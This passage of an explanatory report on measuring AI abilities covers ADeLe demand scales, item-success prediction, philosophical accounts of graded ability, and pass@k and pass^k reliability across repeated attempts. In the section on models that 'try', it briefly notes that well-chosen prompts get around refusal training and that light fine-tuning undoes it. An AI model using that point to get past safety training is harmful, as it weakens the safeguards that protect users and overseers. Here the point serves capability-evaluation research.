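An item at level 4 for natural sciences and level 2 for everything else counts towards the natural sciences curve. If it also required level 5 quantitative reasoning, it would not count, because a failure might then be due to the mathematics. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from 2024, this rule left 3,785 items for natural sciences, and the fitted ability was 4.3. Adding 500 copies of each level 5 item would lower the model's success rate over these items from 62% to below 40%, but would leave its fitted ability at 4.3.

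The area and the 50% point can differ for a system that makes many errors on easy items. For example, a curve that starts at 82% and reaches 50% at level 3 has an area of about 3.4. Using the area also prevents negative abilities, which would make no sense on a scale where 0 means no ability.

Repeating the procedure for each scale gives a profile of 18 abilities. Zhou and colleagues produced profiles for 15 models, from the small Babbage-002, which passed 10% of the items, to OpenAI's o1, which passed 84%. These models are now old, so the patterns are more interesting than the rankings. Abilities on the knowledge scales depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason at length before answering did much better at logical and quantitative reasoning, as one would expect, but also at identifying relevant information and at mind modelling. Even a distilled model (a small model trained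 on the output of a larger one) with 7 billion parameters showed these gains.

The mind modelling result is based on only about 300 items, and Zhou and colleagues advise caution. The dominant-slice rule also makes it hard to attribute a gain to one ability. If an item is at level 4 for both mind modelling and logical reasoning, it counts towards both curves, so a model that got better only at logical reasoning would appear to have improved at both. A measurement layout is meant to separate the two by comparing results across items with different combinations of demands.

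### Predicting success on single items

If the ratings capture what makes items hard, they should help predict which items a system will pass. Zhou and colleagues tested this by training a separate predictor for each of the 15 models. Each predictor was a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees. It estimated the model's chance of passing an item from the item's 18 demand levels and its unguessability, but not from the question itself.

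They compared it with two predictors that used the wording of the question. One turned each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and gave the average of these embeddings to a random forest. The other was the language model Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned to predict from the full text whether the tested model would succeed.

The main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen item the system passed than to a randomly chosen item it failed. Suppose the predictor gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 to three items the system passed, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two items it failed. There are six pairs of a pass and a failure, and the pass has the higher probability in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Perfect ranking gives 1 and random ranking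 gives 0.5. A predictor that gives every item the system's average success rate also has an AUROC of 0.5, however accurate that average is.

The table shows the average AUROC over the 15 models, with more weight for models that passed more items.

| Items to predict | Demand levels | Fine-tuned language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from the same tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
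| Items from unseen tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Items from unseen benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

These figures come from the 2025 version. For the demand levels, the supplement to the *Nature* version gives 0.838, 0.811 and 0.747, which round to the same values.

On familiar tasks, demand levels predicted success no better than a fine-tuned language model did, though training took four seconds on a laptop processor instead of 300 hours on a graphics processor. Demand levels did predict better on unfamiliar tasks, where people most need predictions. The predictor based on embeddings did slightly worse than chance on unseen benchmarks, probably because it had learned which topics went with success in its training data, and those patterns didn't hold on the new benchmarks.

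AUROC measures only how well predictions rank items. Halving every predicted probability would leave it unchanged but make the predictions far too low. Zhou and colleagues therefore also measured the average gap between predicted and actual success rates. For predictions based on demand levels, this gap was about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on unseen benchmarks, compared with 4 and 12 for the fine-tuned model.

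The averages hide a difference between models that matters for today's systems. On unseen benchmarks, AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o but from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, which, unlike GPT-4o, reasons at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues attribute the larger drop mainly to a shortage of very hard items. When a model passes nearly every item, the predictor has few failures to learn from.

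### What the eighteen scales add

Much simpler information also provides a large part of this predictive power. The supplement reports tests of predictors that used only some of the scales or other ratings.

| Information for the predictor | Same tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 demand levels and unguessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| All except atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
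| Six selected scales | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One difficulty rating from GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The fourth row shows that familiarity, length and ease of guessing are good predictors of which items a model will pass. Zhou and colleagues regard this as a flaw in the benchmarks, because the designers say they are measuring other things.

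The last row is a tougher baseline than the language model or the embeddings. GPT-4o simply rated each item's difficulty from 1 to 5. On unseen benchmarks, all the rubrics together improved on that single rating by about 0.05. This is a real gain, but much of what carries over to new benchmarks seems to be general difficulty. The case for 18 scales therefore rests more on explanation than on prediction. A difficulty rating of 4 can help a user avoid a hard item, but it doesn't show whether the item is hard because of the chemistry or the logic.

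The random forest also learns directly from demand levels and results, without using the ability profiles, so its success is stronger evidence for the ratings than for the profiles. Zhou and colleagues tested the profiles separately with a formula that requires no training. For each scale, the formula applies σ to the system's ability minus the item's demand, then combines the results in a kind of average. The best version, which includes a term for guessing, had an AUROC of 0.76 on the full set of items. The profiles therefore contain useful information, but less than the random forest gets from the ratings.

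The formula also fits poorly with the explanation that motivates the profiles. Zhou and colleagues describe a system with four abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 and an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They write that we should expect failure because the second ability is too low. On the four scales, σ gives 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88. Multiplying these, as a measurement layout would, gives a 7% chance of success. But the best version of the averaging formula, without the guessing term, gives 57%, because the three strong abilities make up for the weak one. Multiplying all 18 values, however, would predict failure on almost every item, because each value lowers the product even when the ability comfortably exceeds the demand. It is therefore still unclear how the abilities combine.

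### Whether the abilities depend on other systems

Zhou and colleagues claim that ADeLe's ability estimates, unlike those from item response models, do not depend on which other systems took the test. This is true of the calculation, which uses the item ratings and one system's answers, so testing a much stronger model would not change GPT-4o's profile.

The linear logistic test model, a psychometric method from 1973, also derives an item's difficulty from what it requires. But it estimates how much each requirement matters from a whole population's answers, and it gives each person only one ability score.

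Other AI models still influence ADeLe before a system's profile is calculated. GPT-4o rated the items' demands and helped to decide which items were faulty. ADeLe includes only benchmarks on which models of about GPT-4's level scored below 75%, and it leaves out items for which two AI graders disagreed about GPT-4o's answers. With different models in these roles, the same system might have received a somewhat different profile.

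The ratings could also be circular, because GPT-4o rated the items and was also one of the 15 tested models, and the easiest of them to predict. It may have given high ratings to items that it found hard. To check, Zhou and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3, another company's model, rate the items instead. The average AUROC hardly changed (0.84, 0.81 and 0.74), and GPT-4o was still the easiest to predict on familiar tasks, at 0.88. This is good evidence against a bias peculiar to GPT-4o, though it doesn't rule out a bias that both language models share.

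An ability score that doesn't depend on which other systems were tested can still depend on the items. Adding copies of existing level 5 items leaves the score unchanged, but new level 5 items from another benchmark might be easier or harder than the old ones, or combine the chosen demand with different secondary demands. In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the dominant-slice rule makes the curves depend on how demands are correlated in their set of items.

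A reduced set of 6,179 items gave nearly the same profiles, but that set came from the same benchmarks, with near-duplicates removed. A stronger test would estimate each profile from ten of the benchmarks and again from the other ten. The fall in AUROC on unseen benchmarks is a reason to expect the two estimates to differ somewhat.

### Objections to the scales

The list of abilities and the wording of the rubrics are human choices. Other researchers might merge critical thinking with logical reasoning, or split formal sciences into mathematics and programming. Zhou and colleagues accept that culture shapes every such list and invite others to extend theirs. Their main defence is that the scales predict well. Ratings based on Bloom's taxonomy, a standard list of educational goals, gave an AUROC of only 0.66 on familiar tasks. Their list therefore predicts better than some alternatives, but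 many other lists could predict about equally well, as the six selected scales nearly did.

A related objection is that the levels may only put items in order. Zhou and colleagues intend a ratio scale, like length or weight, on which level 4 is twice as demanding as level 2. But GPT-4o rated items by choosing among six described levels, which does not ensure that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 1 to 2. Zhou and colleagues concede in their supplement that the type of scale is controversial in item response theory, because stretching a scale can leave the model's fit unchanged. They reply that their levels have a meaning outside the model, through the share of people who could solve an item, but the reply is weakened because they did not measure those shares.

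They report that abilities rose less between the two largest models in a family than between smaller ones, and conclude that the benefits of size taper off. That conclusion depends on the steps between levels being equal, as do claims about the pace of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Besides the observed success rates, Zhou and colleagues fit the curve to an assumed success rate of zero at level 20, which they give half of the total weight. They consider this plausible because, by their rule of thumb, only one person in 10¹⁹ could solve an item at that level, and far fewer people than that have ever lived. But the same is true at level 13, so the rule gives no particular reason to choose level 20. It also doesn't guarantee that a machine would fail wherever every person would.

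The artificial point hardly matters for a system whose success rate drops steeply between levels 2 and 5, because the curve would be near zero at level 20 anyway. It matters most for strong systems. Suppose a system passes 85%, 84%, 83%, 81% and 80% of the items at levels 1 to 5. A least-squares curve through those five points reaches 50% only at about level 20. Adding the artificial point at half the weight lowers that to just above level 8. The second estimate is more believable, but it comes largely from the assumption behind the artificial point. Ability estimates well above 5 are therefore poor evidence of how far a system's ability extends.

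The remedy is to add harder items. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they have very few good items at level 5 or above, and they propose a second rubric that would sort those items into levels from 5 to 10+. Harder items matter more with each generation of models, since o1 already succeeded on a good share of level 5 items in 2024.

Some scales also lack suitable items at lower levels. Most of the benchmarks demand no mind modelling or spatial reasoning. Among items where one demand was dominant, Zhou and colleagues found that success fell as that demand rose, except on the scale for spatial and physical reasoning. They attribute this exception to the choice of benchmarks and want to keep the scale. But a model's spatial ability is inferred from how its success rate falls as the spatial rating rises. If the rate doesn't fall, the published estimates for that scale may depend more on the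 artificial point than on the models' answers.

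## What it means to have an ability to a degree

An item response model turns a system's answers into a number, θ, which evaluators call the system's ability. This number can be interpreted in three ways, and neither the mathematics nor the test results settle which is right. A fitted ability of 1.2 may be just a convenient summary of the system's answers. It may instead estimate a real property that causes the system to pass some items and fail others. Or it may describe a disposition, meaning how the system would do on suitable items under suitable conditions, much as calling a glass fragile describes what would happen if someone dropped it. The interpretations differ on whether a system can have an ability that it never shows, and on why anyone should expect the number to hold for new items.

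### A summary of scores

Borsboom (2009), in *Latent variables*, quotes the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's warning that anyone who turns the adjective "able" into the noun "ability" is "in trouble". The noun suggests a thing inside the test-taker that explains the successes, although only the successes have been observed. Such doubts persist. Replication Index's *Attack on the Pseudometricians* (2024), a blog post defending latent variables, reports that the psychologist Revelle compared them to the Easter bunny in 2023.

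Some numbers in AI evaluation are summaries. Epoch AI's "Claudiness" is a weighted sum of benchmark scores, so it can't cause them. Socioeconomic status is similar, because a pay rise improves someone's status without being caused by that improvement.

Item response models treat the answers as depending on θ, rather than θ as depending on the answers. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argue that this makes sense only if θ stands for something real. If an ability were just a weighted score on certain items, every set of items would define a different ability. An adaptive test like ATLAS, which gives each system different items, would then measure something different in each system, and comparing the results would be pointless.

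Their other main argument is that an estimate of ability can be wrong only if there is a real ability for it to be wrong about. If John gets a higher estimate than Jane, psychometricians accept that Jane may still be the more able of the two, and they can use their models to calculate the probability of such a mistake.

A defender of the summary reading can point out that Li and colleagues measured ATLAS's errors by comparing its estimates with those from the full set of items, which doesn't require a hidden property. But this reply works only for a fixed bank of items, and evaluators usually care about items that nobody has written yet.

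### A cause of the responses

Borsboom and colleagues show that using these models in the normal way commits people to the existence of a real property. They don't claim that the property always exists, and a good model fit doesn't prove that it does. They cite a 1978 demonstration in which people tossed coins and the analyst treated each toss as an answer to an item. The results fitted the Rasch model perfectly. This can happen because the model allows everyone to have the same ability and every item to have a difficulty equal to it. A second round of tosses would show that differences in the first scores were due to chance, because different people would probably get the most heads. Rankings of AI systems tend to repeat from one half of a test to the other, so they reflect something more stable than coin tosses.

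Good fit doesn't even show that the property comes in degrees. In a model with one general factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Suppose that there are instead just two kinds of system, capable and incapable, with only chance differences within each kind. The covariance between tests j and k is then

p(1 − p) · δⱼ · δₖ,

where p is the share of capable systems and δⱼ is the gap between the two kinds' average scores on test j. This is again a constant times one number per test, so the correlations look exactly as they would with a general factor. The same equivalence holds for larger numbers. According to Borsboom and colleagues, the correlations behind the "Big Five" dimensions of personality would fit six types of people equally well. Analysts who want to show that an ability is graded therefore need other evidence, such as scores that spread out smoothly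 instead of falling into two clumps.

### From differences between systems to a cause inside one

Borsboom and colleagues argue that even if a property causes the differences between test-takers, it is a fallacy to conclude that the same property is at work inside each of them, so that Einstein's high intelligence caused his correct answers. The usual data compare many test-takers at one time. In the model, each test-taker's ability is a constant, and a constant can't vary together with anything. The data therefore support only a claim about sampling, that the score would have been lower if the tester had drawn a less intelligent person instead of Einstein. They don't show that Einstein himself would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent.

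We know that making a person taller has the same effect on what they can reach as replacing them with a taller person. Einstein in platform shoes could get to the same shelf as someone taller. Nobody has shown the same for intelligence, and it doesn't follow from the fit of the model, because a model can fit a population without fitting most of its members individually.

Suppose scores in mathematics and law correlate at 0.9 across 50 AI models because larger models do better at both. The general factor correctly describes how the models differ, but it is not a single quantity inside each model that controls both abilities. Training one of the models further on mathematics might leave its legal ability unchanged, or even reduce it.

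The probabilities in the model can be interpreted in the same two ways. If people at John's level have a 70% chance of passing an item, each of them might pass on 70% of attempts, or 70% of them might always pass while the rest always fail. Psychometricians can't find out which by repeating the question, because people remember it. AI systems can be tested this way if each attempt starts fresh, and METR's results for GPT-5 on tasks of similar length showed a mixture of the two patterns.

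*What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2015), a later reply to the philosopher Weinberger, takes the point further. Saying that John has a score of 1 on a general factor of intelligence means only that 84% of the population score lower. If everyone else improved, John's score could fall to 0 without any change in John. Borsboom offers this case as a counterexample to Weinberger's claim that whatever causes differences in a population must also be a cause within at least one individual. But he doesn't recommend this interpretation of the score, because research on, say, the neural basis of personality would make no sense under it.

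The argument applies to scales that take their zero and unit from a population. It applies less strongly to METR's time horizons or ADeLe's profiles, which would stay the same if every other AI system disappeared. Each of these results describes one system, but that doesn't mean it measures a single cause inside that system.

### Success when a model "tries"

Philosophers since David Hume have analysed "she can swim" as "she would swim if she tried". Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this conditional analysis to AI, proposing that a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X were it to "try". They want the definition to exclude coincidental successes. If a user tells a model to answer "57" to everything and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the correct answer is no evidence that the model can add.

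A model tries to do X, in the sense used here, if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X. This doesn't require the model to have intentions. Harding and Sharadin propose testing whether the output changes when the question changes in a way that matters to X, and stays the same when the question changes in a way that doesn't. A model that is trying to add 23 and 34 should give a different answer if the 23 becomes 24, but not if "plus" replaces the plus sign. Its answer can be wrong and still count as an attempt. The model that was told to answer "57" fails the first part of the test.

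They also have to separate the model from its circumstances, so they identify it with the mathematical function that its parameters and architecture define. The prompt, the method of choosing words from the model's probabilities, any content filter and even the program that splits text into pieces are background conditions. (A "system", by contrast, includes its prompt and tools.) They regard this boundary as a convention and suggest treating whatever stays the same in every evaluation as part of the model.

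The resulting procedure is as follows:

1. Write many questions that call for X.
2. Put them to the model under several sets of background conditions.
3. Use a test chosen in advance to decide which answers were attempts, and discard the others.
4. Conclude that the model can do X if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the answers that remain.

Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 additions and gets 76 of the other 80 right. Its success rate is 76% over all the items, but 95% over those it tries.

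Putting a few solved examples before the question in a prompt mostly helps the model attempt the right task. Telling it to reason step by step raises its chance of success once it is attempting that task. A prompt that works well for one model may hinder another, so Harding and Sharadin argue that a fair comparison should test each model under the conditions in which it does best.

Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, changes a model's parameters and so produces a different model. But if a little fine-tuning is enough to make a model succeed at X, that is indirect evidence that the original could already do X. Harding and Sharadin think that training a model on human ratings to refuse harmful requests mostly makes it less likely to try, and doesn't change what it could do if it tried. In support, they point out that well-chosen prompts get around such training and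 that further fine-tuning easily undoes it.

The procedure's weak point is that it discards answers when the model doesn't seem to be trying. A model that lacks the ability may give a stock answer that doesn't change with the question, which looks just like not trying. Discarding such answers would remove the failures that show a lack of ability. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions, so evaluators should report how many answers they discarded and how difficult those questions were. The analysis also treats ability as yes-or-no. To measure degrees of ability, we would have to use the success rate among attempts, or the range of conditions under which that rate stays high.

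### Success across possible situations

*Agents' Abilities* (Jaster, 2020) proposes the success view of ability for people and other agents, and degrees are central to it. On this view, an agent has an ability to do X if it does X in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which it intends to. Jaster calls this proportion the modal success rate. An agent's track record, the share of its actual attempts that succeeded, is only evidence about that rate.

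The view is partly a response to philosophers who say that having an ability means success is possible. Jaster imagines two weather forecasters, one whose method works for 99% of weather patterns and another whose method works for 55%. A correct forecast is possible for both, so an account based on possibility can't explain why the first is better, while an account based on proportions can.

Quality matters as well as frequency. Jaster offers a simple formula for combining them:

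SR = m · R + n · A.

R is the share of situations in which the agent performs, A is the average quality of its performances (counting 0 for situations where it doesn't perform), and m and n are weights. Suppose one pianist gets through a piece in 90% of situations with a quality of 0.5, and another in 60% with a quality of 0.9. Then A is 0.45 for the first pianist and 0.54 for the second. If R and A each have a weight of 0.5, the first pianist scores higher, by 0.68 to 0.57. If A has a weight of 0.9 and R has 0.1, the second scores higher, by 0.55 to 0.50. On items marked right or wrong, every success has a quality of 1, so R and A are equal and only the share of successes matters.

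Which situations are relevant depends on what we hold fixed. A gymnast with a broken arm can do a handstand if we hold only training and physique fixed, but can't if we hold the broken arm fixed too. In Jaster's terms, the gymnast has the general ability but lacks the specific one. How high the proportion must be also depends on context.

Although this version of the view mentions intentions, Jaster extends it to abilities that don't involve them, such as digestion. These abilities need only a trigger to which the behaviour counts as a successful response. For an AI system, the trigger could be a question.

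If we define ability as a proportion, a system's ability goes up when we include more easy cases, such as small mazes, even though the system hasn't changed. Average scores have the same problem. Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by specifying the difficulty. "Solves 10-square mazes" and "solves 20-square mazes" are then separate abilities, each with its own modal success rate, and a characteristic curve shows how the rate falls as the mazes grow. On this reading, θ is the position of that curve.

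### Lucky successes

The philosopher Anthony Kenny could never remember how to spell "seize", so he guessed every time and was right about half the time. *Chance, Ability, and Control* (Mandelkern, 2023) argues that even a fluke shows that someone was able to succeed on that occasion, which implies that Kenny was able to spell the word each time he guessed right. The evidence comes from how people judge probabilities. Suppose a small child hits the bullseye on one dart throw in a thousand, and there is a 50% chance that she will throw at 3 o'clock. The chance that she will hit the bullseye then is 0.05%, but the chance that she will be able to hit it still seems to be 0.1%. If ability required a good chance of success, the second figure should be zero, since we already know that her chance of success is low.

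This is a fair objection to requiring reliability for every kind of ability, but it matters little for AI evaluation because evaluators want to know about general abilities. Mandelkern agrees that one fluke doesn't show that the child can hit bullseyes in general, and Jaster agrees that one success is enough for the most specific kind of ability.

Guessing is another problem for the success view. A system that always picks the second of four options has a modal success rate of about 25%, but it knows nothing. Jaster's own example is drawing a red card from a deck, which succeeds half the time by "mere luck". A success rate therefore needs a comparison with chance, like the guessing floor in the three-parameter model. Under Harding and Sharadin's test, the system's successes don't count as attempts, because it still picks the second option after the options are reordered, so its answer changes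 when it shouldn't.

### Masked abilities

Philosophers say that an ability is masked when an agent keeps it but something prevents its use, as when a gust of wind blows a good golfer's ball off course. Refusals can mask an AI system's ability. The system in the earlier five-item example has an ability of 1 and is expected to pass 3.33 items. If it refuses one item in five at random and the evaluator marks refusals as failures, it will pass 2.67 on average, and the Rasch estimate will be about 0.2. On the summary reading, this estimate is the system's ability on this test, but on the other two readings it may be badly wrong.

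Harding and Sharadin consider a content filter that blocks every harmful answer. The model keeps its general ability to produce such answers but lacks that ability when deployed behind the filter. Training that perfectly prevented harmful answers is a harder case for them. If a model never tried to write hate speech under any prompt, we would probably say that it couldn't, but it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried.

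Jaster discusses a similar case, a coma patient who would raise her arm if she intended to but can't form the intention. If we hold the coma fixed, she doesn't intend to raise her arm in any situation we consider. Her modal success rate is then zero divided by zero, which isn't "sufficiently high", so she lacks the ability. If we also consider situations in which she isn't in a coma, she has it. Similarly, a model trained to always refuse a task lacks the ability to do it if we hold the training fixed, but may have it if we don't. Holding the training fixed is reasonable for a model that people can use only through its developer's website, but not for one that anyone can download and fine-tune.

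### Equal abilities, different methods

Suppose two systems each get 90% of two-digit additions right. One carries digits from column to column and sometimes makes mistakes. The other has memorised the answers to 90% of the additions. They have the same θ, and they also have the same modal success rate if the relevant situations are two-digit additions. But only the first is likely to do well on three-digit additions.

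Harding and Sharadin would discard the second system's passes if changing the numbers exposed the memorising. They cite the case of BERT, a language model from 2018 that did well on tests of whether one sentence implies another. Researchers found that it relied largely on shortcuts, such as checking whether the two sentences shared enough words. Its success rate dropped on items for which the shortcuts gave wrong answers.

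But they allow that someone who had memorised every case would have the ability. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so someone who had memorised all the sums would count as able to add two-digit numbers, though not as able to add in general. Their test also can't distinguish between two methods that produce the same answers under all conditions. Researchers would have to look inside the models to do that.

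Equal θ doesn't settle the matter for a realist either. Two systems could have equal amounts of a real ability even if different mechanisms produce it, just as a brick tower and a steel tower can have the same height. But the realist must explain what the systems have equal amounts of, if it is neither the mechanism nor just the pattern of success.

### What a graded claim commits us to

| Reading | Meaning of "A has more of this ability than B" | Relevant evidence beyond the scores |
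|---|---|---|
| Summary | A has a higher weighted score on these items | None needed |
| Disposition | A would succeed in a larger share of the relevant situations, or up to a higher difficulty | New and reworded items, other prompts, light fine-tuning |
| Real cause | A has more of a property that produces success | Changes to one system that raise, lower or disable the property |

The disposition reading seems the best supported for most uses of AI evaluations. Borsboom and colleagues' argument about error, which they use against the summary reading, doesn't apply to the disposition reading, because there is a fact about how often a system would succeed, and an estimate can be wrong about it. The disposition reading also doesn't require a single cause inside the system. But it commits evaluators to predictions about situations they haven't tested. If a score stops predicting success when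 the items or prompts change, it was only a summary of the test results.

The causal reading makes a stronger prediction, which researchers can test on a single model. If θ in the Rasch model is one property that produces success on every item, raising it by one unit should multiply the odds of success on every item by about 2.7. A success rate of 27% should rise to 50%, one of 50% to 73%, and one of 88% to 95%. When Kordi and colleagues trained small models, the gains were far from uniform across levels of difficulty. This is evidence against treating θ as a single property in those models, but it doesn't rule out a common cause, because training can change several things at once.

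## What a partial success rate shows

Three systems can each score 60% on a test for quite different reasons.

Systems can reach a 60% success rate in different ways. An erratic system has a 60% chance of success on every attempt at every item. A consistent one always passes six items in ten and always fails the other four. A third system, taking a test with four options per question, knows about 47% of the answers and reaches about 60% by guessing at random on the rest.

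If each system attempts each item once, the scores can't tell them apart. Eight attempts at each item can.

| System | Success rate over all attempts | Items passed at least once in eight attempts | Items passed all eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 60% | 99.9% | 1.7% |
| Consistent | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Guessing | 60% | 94.7% | 46.7% |

The probability that the erratic system fails all eight attempts at an item is 0.4⁸, or less than one in a thousand. The probability that it passes all eight is 0.6⁸, or about one in sixty. The guessing system has a 90% chance of guessing an answer it doesn't know at least once in eight tries. But it almost never guesses right all eight times, so the share of items it passes on all eight attempts is very close to the share of answers it knows.

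### Correcting for guessing

The 47% comes from a simple correction. Suppose a system knows a share k of the answers and has a chance c of guessing each of the others. Its success rate is then x = k + (1 − k)c, so

k = (x − c) / (1 − c).

With x = 0.6 and c = 0.25, k is 0.35/0.75, or 0.467. The three-parameter model applies this correction item by item, through its guessing floor.

The correction assumes that a system either knows an answer or guesses at random among all the options, which is often false. A system that can always rule out two of the four options guesses right half the time when it doesn't know the answer, so if it scores 60%, it knows only 20% of the answers. Repeating the questions exposes guesses only if the guesses vary, so evaluators should also shuffle the options.

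### Variation between items and between attempts

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variation in a system's results into two parts:

total variance = variance between items + average variance between attempts at the same item.

If p is the system's chance of success on an item, the between-item part is the variance of p across items, and the between-attempt part is the average of p(1 − p). The total depends only on the overall success rate, so it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three systems. All of it is between attempts for the erratic system, because p is the same for every item, and all of it is between items for the consistent system. The guessing system has 0.14 between items and 0.10 between attempts.

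Two attempts per item are enough to estimate the split. The two results differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so the variance between attempts is half the share of items on which they differ. That share would be about 48% for the erratic system, 20% for the guessing system and zero for the consistent one. Takayama and Shimizu caution that attempts may not be independent even if each starts in a fresh session. Several may fail together if a tool they all need is down.

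The split also determines how much repeated attempts improve a score. With N items and K attempts at each, the standard error of the overall success rate is

√((variance between items + variance between attempts / K) / N).

On a test of 100 items with one attempt each, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points for all three systems. Eight attempts per item reduce it to 1.7 points for the erratic system, but it stays at 4.9 for the consistent one, which can be measured more precisely only with more items. According to Wang, however, someone who cares only about these particular items, such as a list of open research problems, can ignore the variance between items.

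When Wang compared pairs of models across many benchmarks, the variation between attempts was usually larger than the variation between items. Items can still differ considerably in difficulty, but similar models tend to find the same ones hard, so most of that variation cancels when an evaluator compares two models item by item. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an evaluator who compares only overall scores can reliably detect differences of about 11 points or more. Comparing the models item by item and averaging repeated attempts lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

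### pass@k and pass^k

Researchers summarise repeated attempts with two measures. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at an item succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed, each averaged over the items. The first became common in research on programs written by models, and the second comes from τ-bench, a 2024 simulation of customer service. If attempts are independent,

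pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − p)^k, and pass^k = average of p^k.

The last two columns of the table above are therefore pass@8 and pass^8.

Evaluators don't know p, only that c out of m attempts succeeded. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, use estimates that count the possible sets of k attempts. For each item, these are

pass@k: 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k), and pass^k: C(c, k) / C(m, k),

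where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose a system passes an item six times in ten. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and six of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 0.024. Simply calculating 0.6⁵ gives 0.078. That shortcut is too high on average, because taking the fifth power magnifies overestimates of p more than it shrinks underestimates.

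The overall success rate is also not enough to calculate pass^k. For a system that averages 60%, pass^8 can be anything from 1.7%, if every item has the same success rate p, to 60%, if every item is always passed or always failed. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) adds that raising p to the power k can give the wrong result even for a single item, because attempts are often not independent.

### How reliably systems repeat a success

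Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open models on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a system has to fix a reported problem in real software. They ran each model with two sets of tools and two randomness settings, making ten attempts at each task in every combination, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

DeepSWE, a model with 32 billion parameters, succeeded on 34.4% of attempts with one set of tools. Its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, these would have been 88% and 0.5%. Devstral-2, a larger model, succeeded on 63.5% of attempts with the other set of tools, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. Both models fall between the erratic system and the consistent one, because some tasks are much harder for them than others but chance also affects which tasks they solve.

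Results varied even at a temperature of zero, which is supposed to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. Small rounding differences in the computation can still change a word. Bjarnason and colleagues found that attempts often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies. Setting the temperature to zero also lowered DeepSWE's success rate with the second set of tools from 31.4% to 20.4% and did not make its overall score steadier.

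Li, Ko and colleagues (2026; not the group behind ATLAS) ran a larger test of repetition in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. In each attempt, the model talks to a simulated customer or employee and uses the company's software. It passes only if the database ends up exactly as it should, and a few tasks also check the final reply.

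| Model | Success rate over all attempts | Tasks always solved | Tasks sometimes solved | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same success rate, but Astra got the same result in all 20 attempts on three-quarters of the tasks, and Kimi-K3 on only a fifth. Astra never solved 147 of the tasks, but Kimi-K3 solved at least 116 of them in one or more attempts, so most of them were possible. Retrying failed tasks would therefore help much more with Kimi-K3, but Astra would be suitable for far more tasks if a user needs them done correctly every time.

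Some of the inconsistency comes from outside the tested models. Another language model plays the customer, and its replies vary between attempts. The researchers also counted technical errors, such as failed connections, as failures. These problems are unlikely to explain such a large gap between two models tested in the same way, but they may make every model look less consistent than it is.

The gaps are also large in smaller studies. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 made five attempts at each of 17 programming tasks in engineering simulation and had a pass@3 of 96.5% and a pass^3 of 77.1%. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 26 of 48 tasks at least once in three attempts but only 15 every time. It failed every attempt on a different group of 18 tasks.

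In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency separately from success. They average (2p − 1)² across items, where p is the system's chance of passing an item. The result is 1 if a system always passes or always fails each item and 0 if it passes every item half the time. The erratic system would score 0.04, the guessing system 0.6 and the consistent system 1. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. All the models had low consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

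A weak model can score well on this measure by failing reliably, which may partly explain the result for smaller models. Using only five attempts also makes systems look more consistent than they are. The erratic system would score about 0.23 on average instead of 0.04, because five attempts will sometimes all agree by chance. The tested models are therefore probably even less consistent than reported.

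Repeated attempts also show how much tasks of similar length differ in difficulty. METR tried a version of its time horizon model in which tasks of the same length can have different chances of success, and assumed that these differences account for a tenth of the variance. If so, a system would pass all eight attempts on only about 2% of the tasks at its horizon. GPT-5 did so on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so the real differences must be much larger.

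### Which claims the evidence supports

People make several kinds of claim on the basis of partial success, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Erratic system | Consistent system |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It has done this once" | One success that was not luck or a shortcut | True of nearly every item after a few tries | True of six items in ten |
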